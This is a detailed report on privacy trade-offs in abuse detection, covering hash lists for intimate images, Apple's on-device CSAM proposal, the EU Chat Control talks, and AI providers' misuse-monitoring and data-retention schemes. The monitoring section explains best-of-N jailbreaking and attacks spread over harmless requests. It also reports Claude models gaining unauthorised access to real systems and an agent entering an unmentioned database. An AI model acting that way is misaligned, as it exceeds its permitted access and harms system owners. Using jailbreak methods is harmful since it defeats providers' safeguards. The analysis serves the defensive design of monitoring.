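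Hash functions that rely on a trained neural network may also expose the pictures used to train it. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) describes a method for reconstructing such pictures. The paper covers only hash functions of this kind and gives no evidence about PDQ, but the risk is a reason not to train a new hash function on victims' photos.

Take It Down's promise is therefore too strong, though nobody in these studies has recovered an intimate photo from a PDQ hash. Take It Down could honestly say that a hash could reveal the rough layout of a picture and perhaps allow a plausible but unreliable likeness. PhotoDNA hashes leak more, and StopNCII.org uses both types. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 about the promise and got no reply. They advise people to report a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect it soon will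 be. Someone with such a reason has much more to fear from the photo appearing on a social network than from a thief who steals the hash list and produces a rough likeness.

### Testing a picture against a stolen list

Anyone who already has a picture can check a stolen list for it without reversing a hash. They compute the picture's hash with free software and look for a hash on the list that differs from it by 31 bits or fewer. If they find one, somebody has almost certainly reported that picture.

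A former partner who took the photo could learn from a match that the victim has sought help, and might retaliate. An abuser can already try to check this by uploading the picture to a platform, but with a stolen list they could test thousands of pictures without any platform noticing. A blackmailer with a collection of leaked nudes and names could pick out the people who had registered their pictures, who are probably among those most afraid of exposure. If the list also kept StopNCII.org's grouping by case, a single match would reveal how many other pictures the same person had registered.

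This test is a more serious threat than hash inversion because it needs no training data and gives a fairly reliable answer, and because the people with most reason to run it often have the picture already. Cryptographic hashes don't prevent it. The MD5 hashes that StopNCII.org uses for videos don't show what is in a video, but anyone with the exact file can check whether it is on the list. With a perceptual hash, a resized or compressed copy is enough, but it must be a copy of the same picture. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tried 1,000 different photos of products in their registry, PDQ almost never matched them to the registered photo.

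### Protecting a hash list

A list of two million PDQ hashes takes up only 64 MB, so an employee or intruder could copy it in seconds. Each platform that keeps its own copy is another place to steal it from. If each of 15 partners had a 1% chance of leaking the list in a given year, the chance that at least one would leak it would be about 14%. Ofcom points out that when a picture is personal data, its hash generally is too. Every partner may therefore also have legal duties for storing and sharing the list.

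**Encryption.** Every partner should encrypt the list in storage and in transit. This takes little work beyond managing the keys, and it protects the list if a disk or backup is stolen. But ordinary encryption does not preserve the similarities between hashes that matching depends on, so the matching server has to decrypt the hashes before comparing them. An intruder on that server, or an employee with access to it, can still copy them.

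Changing the hash could help. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a 256-bit code computed with a secret key from a neural network's description of the picture. Without the right key, their decoder did no better than guessing. Like a keyed hash, the code would also prevent a thief who lacks the key from testing a picture against the list. However, the share of altered copies detected fell from 61.2% to 51.9%. Every partner that hashes its own uploads also needs the key, so a thief who breaks into one of them may get both the key and the list.

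Madden and colleagues propose flipping some bits of each hash at random to make inversion harder. Flipping 10% of the bits in a PDQ hash changes about 26 of them, and two hashes match only if they differ by at most 31. A copy whose hash originally differed by 6 bits would then differ by about 30 on average, so the platform would miss nearly half of such copies. Raising the threshold would recover them but also produce more false matches. Flipping bits did visibly degrade the faces rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes. It would do little to stop an attacker from checking a known picture against a hash, because if the platform can still find matches, so can the attacker.

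The operator can restrict the list of fingerprints to platforms that need it and can protect it. Facebook's *ThreatExchange FAQ* tells members of the company's system for sharing threat data to choose the audience for each item and to take particular care with personal data. But platforms without the list can't block the pictures, so abusers can post them there.

The operator could instead keep the only copy of the list and have platforms send in the hash of each upload. Platforms would not have to store the list, but they would have to wait for an answer about every picture and would depend on the operator's service staying up. The operator would also receive hashes of pictures from millions of people who have nothing to do with abuse. Sending only a hash prefix, as Pwned Passwords allows, works badly here because an altered copy's hash may differ from the original's in any bit, including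 those in the prefix. If the six bits that change when someone enlarges a photo fall at random, matching on a 20-bit prefix would miss about 39% of those copies.

Hawkes and colleagues recommend using private set intersection to compare the hashes that victims report with the hashes of everything stored on a platform. The platform would not learn the hashes of reported pictures that had never appeared on it.

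The researchers acknowledge that standard protocols require too many resources for this, because a large platform stores billions of pictures. More efficient protocols exist for lists of very unequal size, and others let a third party such as NCMEC do much of the work, but the researchers knew of none that did both and left designing one to future work. They don't estimate what resources a platform would need to use one, but it would surely take more than the 80 hours of engineering OnlyFans needed to connect to StopNCII.org.

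Standard private set intersection also finds only identical entries, so it would miss most altered copies like those in McKeown and Buchanan's tests. Only 1.6% of photos kept exactly the same PDQ hash after being enlarged by half, and 23% did after heavy compression. Some researchers are working on ways to compare similar hashes privately. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) combines perceptual hashing with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) proposes a code that lets a server check whether two pictures are similar while limiting what else it learns. Apple designed a private matching system for photos on people's phones.

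Even a perfect protocol has to tell the platform when an upload matches, so an employee there could still test a picture by submitting it. But under the protocol each test has to go through the operator, which can limit the number of tests and look for unusual patterns. For now, an operator can reasonably rely on encryption, a short list of partners, strict limits on which of the partners' staff can export hashes, and removing case numbers from the copies it sends out. It should also choose its hash function carefully, because according to Ofcom there is no known way to convert a database from one perceptual hash to another without the original pictures. Services such as StopNCII.org never had the pictures, so if PDQ turned out to leak more than these studies found, victims would have to hash every picture again before the service could replace it.

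## Matching on the person's own device

A phone can check its owner's pictures without sending them to anyone. However, operators describe very different tools as matching that "runs on your device", and the phrase doesn't specify what happens to the result. A tool may let people choose which pictures to hash and submit the hashes themselves, as StopNCII.org does. It may warn only the device's user. Or it may check every picture of a certain kind and report matches to the operator.

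| Arrangement | What the user learns | What the operator learns | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person chooses what to hash (StopNCII.org) | What they registered and whether it has matched | The hashes, grouped by case | Platforms receive the hashes and see uploads that match |
| The device warns its user (Apple's Communication Safety) | That a picture seems to contain nudity | Nothing | Nothing, unless the user tells them |
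| The device reports matches (Apple's 2021 proposal) | Nothing, unless Apple closes the account | Past a threshold, which photos matched and roughly what they show | A child-protection organisation, and then the police, receive a report |

### A warning that stays on the phone

Communication Safety checks pictures and videos that a child receives or tries to send through Messages, AirDrop and some other Apple features. Apple's web page *Expanded Protections for Children* explains that a classifier on the device looks for nudity. If it finds any, the device blurs the picture, warns the child and offers a way to message someone they trust. Apple doesn't learn of the detection, and the device doesn't alert the parents. The feature is on by default for children, and parents can change the setting.

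Apple originally planned to let parents of children under 13 ask for an alert, according to its review of the system's security (Apple, 2021). The child would get two warnings, the second explaining that opening the picture would notify a parent. The alert would not contain the picture. Apple removed the alert before launching the feature in December 2021. An alert could have harmed a child whose parent was violent, or was the person asking for the pictures.

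Since iOS 18, someone has to enter the family's Screen Time passcode on the child's device before the child can view or send a sensitive image. A child who doesn't know the passcode has to ask a parent for it, which reveals that there is such an image. The software still sends nothing, but the parent learns much the same thing as they would have from the alert.

If Communication Safety's classifier wrongly flags a holiday photo, the child sees an unnecessary warning, but no report is sent. Because a mistake does little harm, Apple can use a classifier that recognises new pictures, even though classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching does. However, the feature doesn't help anyone find the adult who sent the picture. A commenter quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* said that Communication Safety tries to keep children from receiving and sending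 nudity, while the EU's plans aim to catch adults who share abuse material.

Apple also lets other companies' apps use the classifier. Those apps receive the result, so a promise about what Apple learns doesn't cover what the maker of a chat app learns.

### How Apple's 2021 proposal worked

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known CSAM in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. It would have worked like this:

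1. **Image hash.** The phone computes a perceptual hash, NeuralHash, of each photo on its way to iCloud Photos. If the user has turned iCloud Photos off, the phone hashes nothing.

2. **Blinded list.** Apple collects hashes of known CSAM from child-safety organisations, including NCMEC. It blinds each hash with a secret number, as Google does with leaked passwords, and puts the results in a table with random values in the empty slots. Every phone gets the same table as part of its operating system. The phone can't read the entries or distinguish them from the random values.

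3. **Encrypted voucher.** The phone attaches an encrypted package, called a safety voucher, to each upload. It contains a low-resolution copy of the photo. The photo's hash determines two slots where a matching entry could be, and the phone uses the values in those slots to lock the voucher. Apple can open this outer layer only if one of them really is the entry for that photo. The phone never learns whether it was.

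4. **Secret shares.** A second layer of encryption protects the low-resolution copy. The phone uses one key for all the copies in an account and puts a different share of that key in each voucher. Apple can rebuild the key only when it has enough shares from matching photos.

5. **Human review.** Once an account passes the threshold, Apple's servers check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent perceptual hash. Employees then look at those that still match. If they confirm that the pictures are CSAM, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user can appeal.

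The lock in step 3 comes from *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021). Let *H* be the photo's hash as a point on an elliptic curve, and *b* Apple's secret number. The slot contains a value *P*, which equals *Hᵇ* if the photo is on the list. Apple also publishes a fixed point *G* and the value *L* = *Gᵇ*. The phone picks random numbers *r* and *t*, sends *Q* = *Hʳ* × *Gᵗ*, and makes its key from *Pʳ* × *Lᵗ*. Apple raises *Q* to the power *b* and gets *Hʳᵇ* × *Gᵗᵇ*, which equals *Pʳ* × *Lᵗ* if *P* = *Hᵇ*. Otherwise, the two values are unrelated.

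The same calculation works with small numbers, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. With *H* = 3, *G* = 2, *b* = 5, *r* = 2 and *t* = 4, the table entry is 3⁵, which leaves 13, and *L* is 2⁵, which leaves 9. The phone sends 3² × 2⁴, which leaves 6, and makes its key from 13² × 9⁴, which leaves 2. Apple computes 6⁵ and also gets 2. If the slot had contained 4 instead of 13, the phone would have made its key from 4, and Apple's key, made from 2, would not have opened the voucher.

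The shares in step 4 are points on a curve, and the secret key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. If the curve is a straight line, any two points are enough to calculate the key. One point reveals nothing about it, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. A curve of higher degree needs more points. Apple planned a threshold of 30 matches, and its documents require an account to exceed the threshold, so the 31st match would unlock the account.

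### What Apple would have learned

Above the threshold, Apple would have learned exactly how many photos matched and seen a low-resolution copy of each. It would have learned nothing from the vouchers of the other photos. Below the threshold, it could not have opened any of the copies.

Even the number of matches below the threshold is sensitive. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, pointed out that Apple, or anyone who could compel it to share data, might use the count to pick out people to investigate. Apple answered by having each phone create synthetic vouchers, which look like matches but contain only noise. Apple concluded that its servers could not count the real matches or get any information about the user's photos.

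The protocol reveals slightly more than that. According to Bhowmick and colleagues, the server learns which vouchers are in the combined set of real and synthetic matches, so it can count them. Suppose a phone makes 30 synthetic vouchers on average, and Apple sees 55 apparent matches. If each photo has the same small chance of getting a synthetic voucher, synthetic vouchers alone would reach 55 in fewer than one in 30,000 such accounts. Apple could reasonably suspect that some of the 55 were real, though it could not tell which ones or see what they showed.

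### Why the threshold was 30

When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list, three matched by mistake. For its calculations, Apple assumed a much higher false-match rate of one in a million. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

Take someone with 100,000 photos. At one false match in a million, the average number of false matches is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is

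1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

A system that reported people after a single match would thus wrongly flag nearly one in ten people with libraries of this size. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is roughly

0.905 × 0.1³⁰ / 30! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

Here 0.905 is the chance of no false match, and 30! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 30. Apple aimed to keep wrongly flagged accounts below one in a trillion. A threshold of eight would have been enough for 100,000 photos, but Apple chose 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. On the same assumptions, a threshold of 30 meets the target even for a library of more than five million photos.

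This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real photo libraries often contain groups of near-identical images. People take bursts of shots, save edited versions and keep several copies of a favourite. Apple's technical summary *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that NeuralHash is meant to give visually similar images the same hash. If one shot from a burst falsely matches the list, the others may well match too. The protocol counts them separately because it gives each photo its own identifier and share of the key, even if the hashes are the same.

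Suppose the 100,000 photos include 100 bursts of 31 shots, and all the shots in a burst have the same hash. A single false match would then put the whole burst over the threshold. The chance of this happening to at least one burst is about 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 million times Apple's limit of one in a trillion. At the error rate Apple measured, the chance would be about 1 in 330,000. Both estimates are too high for real bursts, where people move and some of the hashes differ, but they show that the one-in-a-trillion figure depends heavily on false matches being independent.

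The protocol could have counted each hash only once by deriving the share from the hash instead of the photo's identifier. Apple could then have seen which of an account's matching photos had the same hash, a small additional leak. The protocol would also have counted an offender's 40 copies of one abusive image as one match.

Human review limits the harm from such an error. The second hash would probably reject an innocent burst, and if it didn't, an employee would see that the pictures were harmless. The user would keep the account but lose some privacy, because a stranger would have looked at small copies of their photos. The second hash also guards against pictures deliberately altered to match the list. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that this works only if the second hash stays secret, since an attacker who knew both hash functions might make a picture that matched under both.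 Apple could keep the second hash on its servers and replace it if it leaked, which would be harder with the one on people's phones.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that governments would make Apple add other kinds of pictures to the list, such as political images. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would include only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions, so no single government could add a picture through an organisation under its control. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple announced this rule and the threshold of 30 only after people objected to the original plan.

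The rule would stop one government from acting alone, but two governments that wanted the same picture on the list could cooperate. Apple replied that its reviewers would see that the picture wasn't CSAM and would report nobody, so someone would have to coerce the reviewers too. But the servers would already have opened the vouchers by then, so Apple would know which accounts had passed the threshold because of a political image. A government able to demand stored data from Apple could get those names without the reviewers' help.

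Users also could not inspect the list. Apple had a good reason to hide it, because offenders could otherwise test their own collections against it and learn which images to delete. Apple proposed to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their phones to confirm that everybody had the same list. Outside auditors could visit Apple and check that the list contained only hashes from the organisations.

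Such an audit would have mattered a good deal because the encryption does not stop Apple from cheating. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could fill the table's empty slots with extra hashes instead of random values, and they leave this problem to safeguards outside the protocol. Even an honest audit would show only where the hashes came from. Neither Apple nor the auditor would see the original pictures, so both would have to trust that the child-safety organisations had classified them correctly.

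The remaining objection was that a phone would examine its owner's photos on behalf of somebody else. Apple replied that the system covered only photos the user was already uploading, and that it revealed less than scanning them on a server would. Both points are true of the design, but Apple set the restriction to uploads in software and could have changed it in an update. The phone could then have examined photos that its owner never meant to send anywhere, which a server would not have received.

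### The withdrawal

Apple postponed the launch about a month after announcing it, according to a note dated 4 September 2021 in *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. It abandoned the plan in December 2022.

In August 2023 Apple gave its reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that was pressing it to look for CSAM in iCloud. It argued that scanning everyone's privately stored data would give thieves new ways to get at it, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Apple had tried to answer similar objections in 2021. Nobody had broken the encryption in the meantime, but Apple had evidently come to agree that promises and audits were too weak to protect against pressure to widen the search.

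### When local matching reduces collection

Local matching reduces collection when it replaces something that would have revealed more, as StopNCII.org did when it took over from Facebook's pilot. Whether Apple's 2021 proposal would have reduced collection depends on what Apple would have done instead. Apple held the keys to photos in iCloud and could have matched them on its servers, which would have revealed far more than the vouchers. But if Apple had otherwise left the photos alone, the vouchers would have extended collection, because Apple would have begun to examine every user's uploads and report some of the users. In December 2022, Apple announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which keeps even Apple from opening the pictures. For people who turned it on, the vouchers would have given Apple information it had no other way to get.

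Matching on the phone always extends collection if it reports on end-to-end encrypted messages, because the operator otherwise receives nothing it can read. This may still be justified, because the images it looks for record serious crimes against children. But its defenders have to show that the benefit justifies the new access, and local matching isn't enough to show that.

A designer should also ask how easily a private warning could become a report. The two versions of Communication Safety used the same kind of classifier, and the main difference was one notification to a parent. Once the classifier is on the phone, sending its results to somebody else takes only a small software change. It also matters whether a person can refuse. Under the 2021 proposal, users could avoid the matching by turning off iCloud Photos, but they would have lost the online copies of all their pictures.

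### The EU's rules on private messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The original draft covered encrypted messages and relied on client-side scanning, in which the phone would check messages before encrypting them. Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected that part, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

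As of 5 December 2026, the EU had no permanent rules on scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. Temporary rules let companies scan unencrypted messages if they choose to. In March 2026, Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the previous temporary rules, which expired on 3 April. New ones followed in July and run until 3 April 2028. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, they exclude end-to-end encrypted messages because of amendments that Parliament adopted. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan under these rules.

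Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the main dispute over the permanent rules. The member states want to let companies scan all users. Parliament wants to require scanning, but only of suspects, and insists on a judge's approval and a search limited to known images. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports, based on a leaked German cable, that at least nine countries want voluntary scanning to also cover new images and grooming (attempts by adults to approach children online for sexual abuse).

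In late November the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that is now less certain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German lawyers' association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of negotiations with Parliament is due on 8 December.

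Child-protection organisations argue that companies need a permanent legal basis to keep looking for abuse. The IWF says that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. A coalition of children's rights advocates wants voluntary detection to cover every form of abuse, including grooming, which can't be detected with a list of known images. The Commission's representative also said that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching on a large scale across the EU. The strongest argument for scanning more widely is that a system limited to suspects would presumably miss offenders nobody suspects yet.

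Many cryptographers and security researchers oppose scanning on this scale. In 2021, a group of them argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed a new open letter, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). The signatories warn that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people, and that an error rate of a few per cent would expose the data of millions. They call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", and support Parliament's plan to scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

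The two sides are partly talking about different tools. At the rate Apple measured for known images, a billion innocent pictures would produce about 30 false matches. A classifier for new images or grooming that was wrong 1% of the time would produce 10 million. The researchers' warning about error rates is therefore a much stronger objection to the scope the nine countries want than to matching known images. However, Apple's test didn't include pictures someone had altered to cause a match.

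Even a perfectly accurate matcher would expand data collection if it covered encrypted messages. Scanning is "voluntary" only for the company. If a messaging service decides to scan, its users can opt out only by leaving the service. If the negotiations fail on 8 December, the temporary rules will continue until April 2028 and will still exclude encrypted messages.

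## Monitoring the use of AI models for misuse

A company that runs an AI model for other people ordinarily has to see what they write, because its computers need the text to answer it, whereas a messaging company can build its service so that it never sees the text. AI providers differ in how much of the text they keep afterwards and who can read it.

Typically, classifiers score each exchange as it happens, and the provider can refuse a request that looks dangerous. The provider then saves the prompt, the response and the scores in an abuse monitoring log, which software, and sometimes an employee, searches for misuse. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer on the company's forum, gave the same 30 days for the OpenAI models that Microsoft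 hosts. A few services are exempt, such as speech transcription, for which OpenAI lists no abuse-monitoring retention.

Large customers can ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider, with stated exceptions, doesn't keep their prompts and responses after answering. The provider's misuse classifiers still score each exchange. OpenAI's version leaves prompts and responses out of the log but appears to let the company keep the scores, which it counts as metadata.

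### Attacks spread over many requests

Providers argue that scoring exchanges one at a time misses the most serious misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A provider that keeps no record of past exchanges can refuse hundreds of these attempts without noticing that they are part of the same attack.

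Some attacks contain no forbidden request. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a thief using a company's stolen credentials is hard to detect without comparing the thief's requests with the company's normal traffic. The same monitoring can catch models that misbehave on their own. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

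Keeping a record of each account's flags can help a provider detect misuse. Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier flags 1% of harmless requests and 5% of the requests in a disguised attack, and that the flags are independent. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 200 requests an ordinary account averages two flags and an attacker's account averages ten. If the provider investigates every account with eight or more flags, it catches about 79% of attackers and investigates only about 1 in 1,000 ordinary accounts.

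Most of the accounts a provider investigates for misuse may be innocent. With a million ordinary accounts and 100 attackers, the provider would investigate about 1,000 harmless accounts to find 79 harmful ones. For this reason, Anthropic still sees value in having a person confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. If the provider's own staff do this, they will mostly be reading conversations in which nobody did anything wrong.

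This detector doesn't need the text. It could work from a running count of flags for each account, which is far less sensitive than 30 days of conversations. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. That is true, but a count meets this requirement. A count fails when the individual requests are so ordinary that they score no higher than anyone else's. To detect that 40 ordinary questions from three accounts all concern the same company's servers, software has to compare the questions themselves, or at least fairly detailed summaries of them. The case for keeping text therefore depends on how common such attacks are. In its public explanations, Anthropic doesn't compare keeping the text with keeping only the scores.

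### The dispute of 2026

Under a retention rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, Anthropic keeps all prompts to and responses from its "covered models" for 30 days, including when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Covered models are those whose capabilities Anthropic considers a large step up from earlier ones, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

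The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans and its ordinary business chat service. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which could either turn on retention in a separate workspace and keep ZDR in the others, or do without the new models.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many customers went without Fable 5 rather than let Anthropic retain their data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Companies in regulated industries also had legal reasons. Anthropic later explained that a business that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update contracts, and that strict rules often govern who may see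 privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's logging requirement. Bloomberg reported a day later that Anthropic would soften that requirement.

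Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. EFS would still keep the data for monitoring, but in cloud storage that the customer controls. Work on it had begun months earlier, although the timing of the announcement makes it look like a response to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-security group, whose roster includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, had spent months on the design with Anthropic.

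Anthropic's data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable remains the default, and the company has extended it to each new model in the series, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

In early December 2026, customers can be under any of several arrangements:

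- OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers. Customers need OpenAI's approval and must set up their own storage.
- EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported. It works with Claude on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with Microsoft's to follow.
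- Some organisations have temporary ZDR on the Fable models for their internal applications while they wait for EFS. Anthropic's *Covered Models* reserves the right to withdraw it, including in response to misuse.
- Other organisations that want Fable must accept the 30-day rule.

### One flagged request in three designs

Suppose a thief steals the key that a bank's software uses to call a model. Over two weeks, the thief asks a few hundred short technical questions about other companies' servers, until monitoring software flags one of the questions. What happens next depends on how the monitoring software is designed. The table describes EFS with all its options turned on.

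| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in storage | Every prompt and response | Exchanges that a classifier or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of traffic |
| Where | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if the customer uses their platforms | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's cloud storage |
| Encryption keys | Anthropic's, or the customer's if eligible | OpenAI's and, optionally, the customer's as well | The customer's |
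| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | The type and severity of an alert | No conversations |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Normal deletion | After 30 days | After 30 days | After 30 days |

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. The flag allows one of a small group of approved reviewers to read them, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Because the thief used the bank's own key, the reviewer may also see the bank's legitimate requests. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days, but its *API and data retention* allows it to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years.

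**Private Safety Processing.** Convective describes the storage steps, and OpenAI's preview explains what happens to the alert:

1. A classifier refers the thief's question for closer examination, or a sampling rule happens to select it.
2. The system encrypts the question and the answer, and writes them to the bank's storage with an expiry date 30 days ahead. The bank must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that records where they are.
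3. OpenAI's software examines the exchange together with related ones. If the bank has added a key of its own, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.
4. OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, and decides whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert.
5. The bank investigates in its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain, it can choose to show OpenAI the content.

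PSP keeps less than Anthropic's rule, which is better for privacy but may leave gaps in the evidence. The thief's early questions probably looked harmless, so no classifier referred them, and only those the sampling rule selected were stored. At a 5% sampling rate, 200 such questions would leave about ten records.

**Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.** Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of a bank's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, says that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and that the bank's security team can fetch it from storage or feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. The team then looks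 up the conversations itself. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring software, and the data stays in that company's environment.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, so a bank that turns on only the storage can't assume that Anthropic's staff have lost access. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and for moving data in and out.

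Giving the case to the bank makes sense here because the bank is a victim. It knows which employees should be asking about servers, wants to find the thief, and can cancel the stolen key. Handing over the case also makes sense when an AI agent breaks into a database its user never mentioned.

Sending alerts to the customer makes much less sense if the customer is the attacker. A front company set up to run cyberattacks would receive a Safety Case about itself and learn which of its methods the software had noticed. OpenAI's design partly addresses this by also sending the alert's type and severity to OpenAI, which can cut off the account without reading any content. Anthropic's announcement says the flags go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a similar signal to Anthropic. For customers with temporary ZDR, Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and enforcement on all traffic.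 If it does the same under EFS, it can still stop an openly dangerous request, but that method misses slow attacks made up of harmless-looking requests. The main protection against front companies is then the approval process, which presumably favours established businesses.

### What "zero" leaves out

Under PSP, "zero retention" means the provider holds no copy. The customer may still hold up to 30 days of encrypted exchanges, and Convective points out that the customer now has to cover them in its own access rules and retention policy. Someone who breaks into the bank's cloud account may find a record of what its employees asked an AI model. Under the older kind of ZDR, that record would not have existed unless the bank had made one itself.

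The providers' own terms contain further exceptions:

- **Suspected CSAM.** OpenAI scans images and files that customers submit. If the classifier detects possible CSAM in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whatever the customer's retention terms. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent CSAM. A false match means that an employee sees an innocent picture, such as a medical photo of a child.
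- **Flagged text.** Anthropic's two-year allowance for flagged sessions applies "even with ZDR" in place. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account of EFS, in which Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. A customer should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing which rule takes precedence.
- **Features that need storage.** Anthropic keeps uploaded files until somebody deletes them or they expire, and it keeps batch jobs for 29 days. The API doesn't refuse such requests from a ZDR customer, so a developer can step outside the arrangement without noticing.
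- **Temporary copies.** To answer repeated prompts faster, OpenAI may keep the model's intermediate calculations on a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours.

OpenAI can replace zero data retention (ZDR) with one of two other arrangements for a particular customer and particular models, if it gives written notice first. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and lets nobody read it unless the law requires it. That exception suggests that somebody could decrypt the logs if a court ordered it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, employees may read content that a classifier has flagged. A company that signs up for ZDR therefore can't be sure of getting the same terms with the next model.

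Consumers have none of these options. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* lists ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as outside ZDR, and Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. OpenAI's European privacy policy allows it to prevent misuse by monitoring any content that people submit or exchange on its services. A bank that asks a model about interest rates can therefore get stronger protection than a person who asks about a pregnancy. Few individuals could run their own storage account, but nothing so far suggests that automated review without human readers would be harder to provide for them than for businesses.

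### Whether customers can verify the promises

Critics have mostly questioned what the providers mean by "can't see". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise about what employees can see does not cover the provider's software, which has to decrypt encrypted conversations, wherever they are, to find a pattern in them. The provider also receives each request in readable form when the model answers it. Customer-managed keys protect only the stored copy, so they don't limit what the provider could do with a request while the model is answering it.

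Those keys do give the customer some oversight. Anthropic says that every operation it performs with a customer's key appears in the audit log of the customer's cloud provider. A bank could notice, for example, that somebody had used its key ten thousand times on a Sunday, but it could not tell from the log what the software had done with the text.

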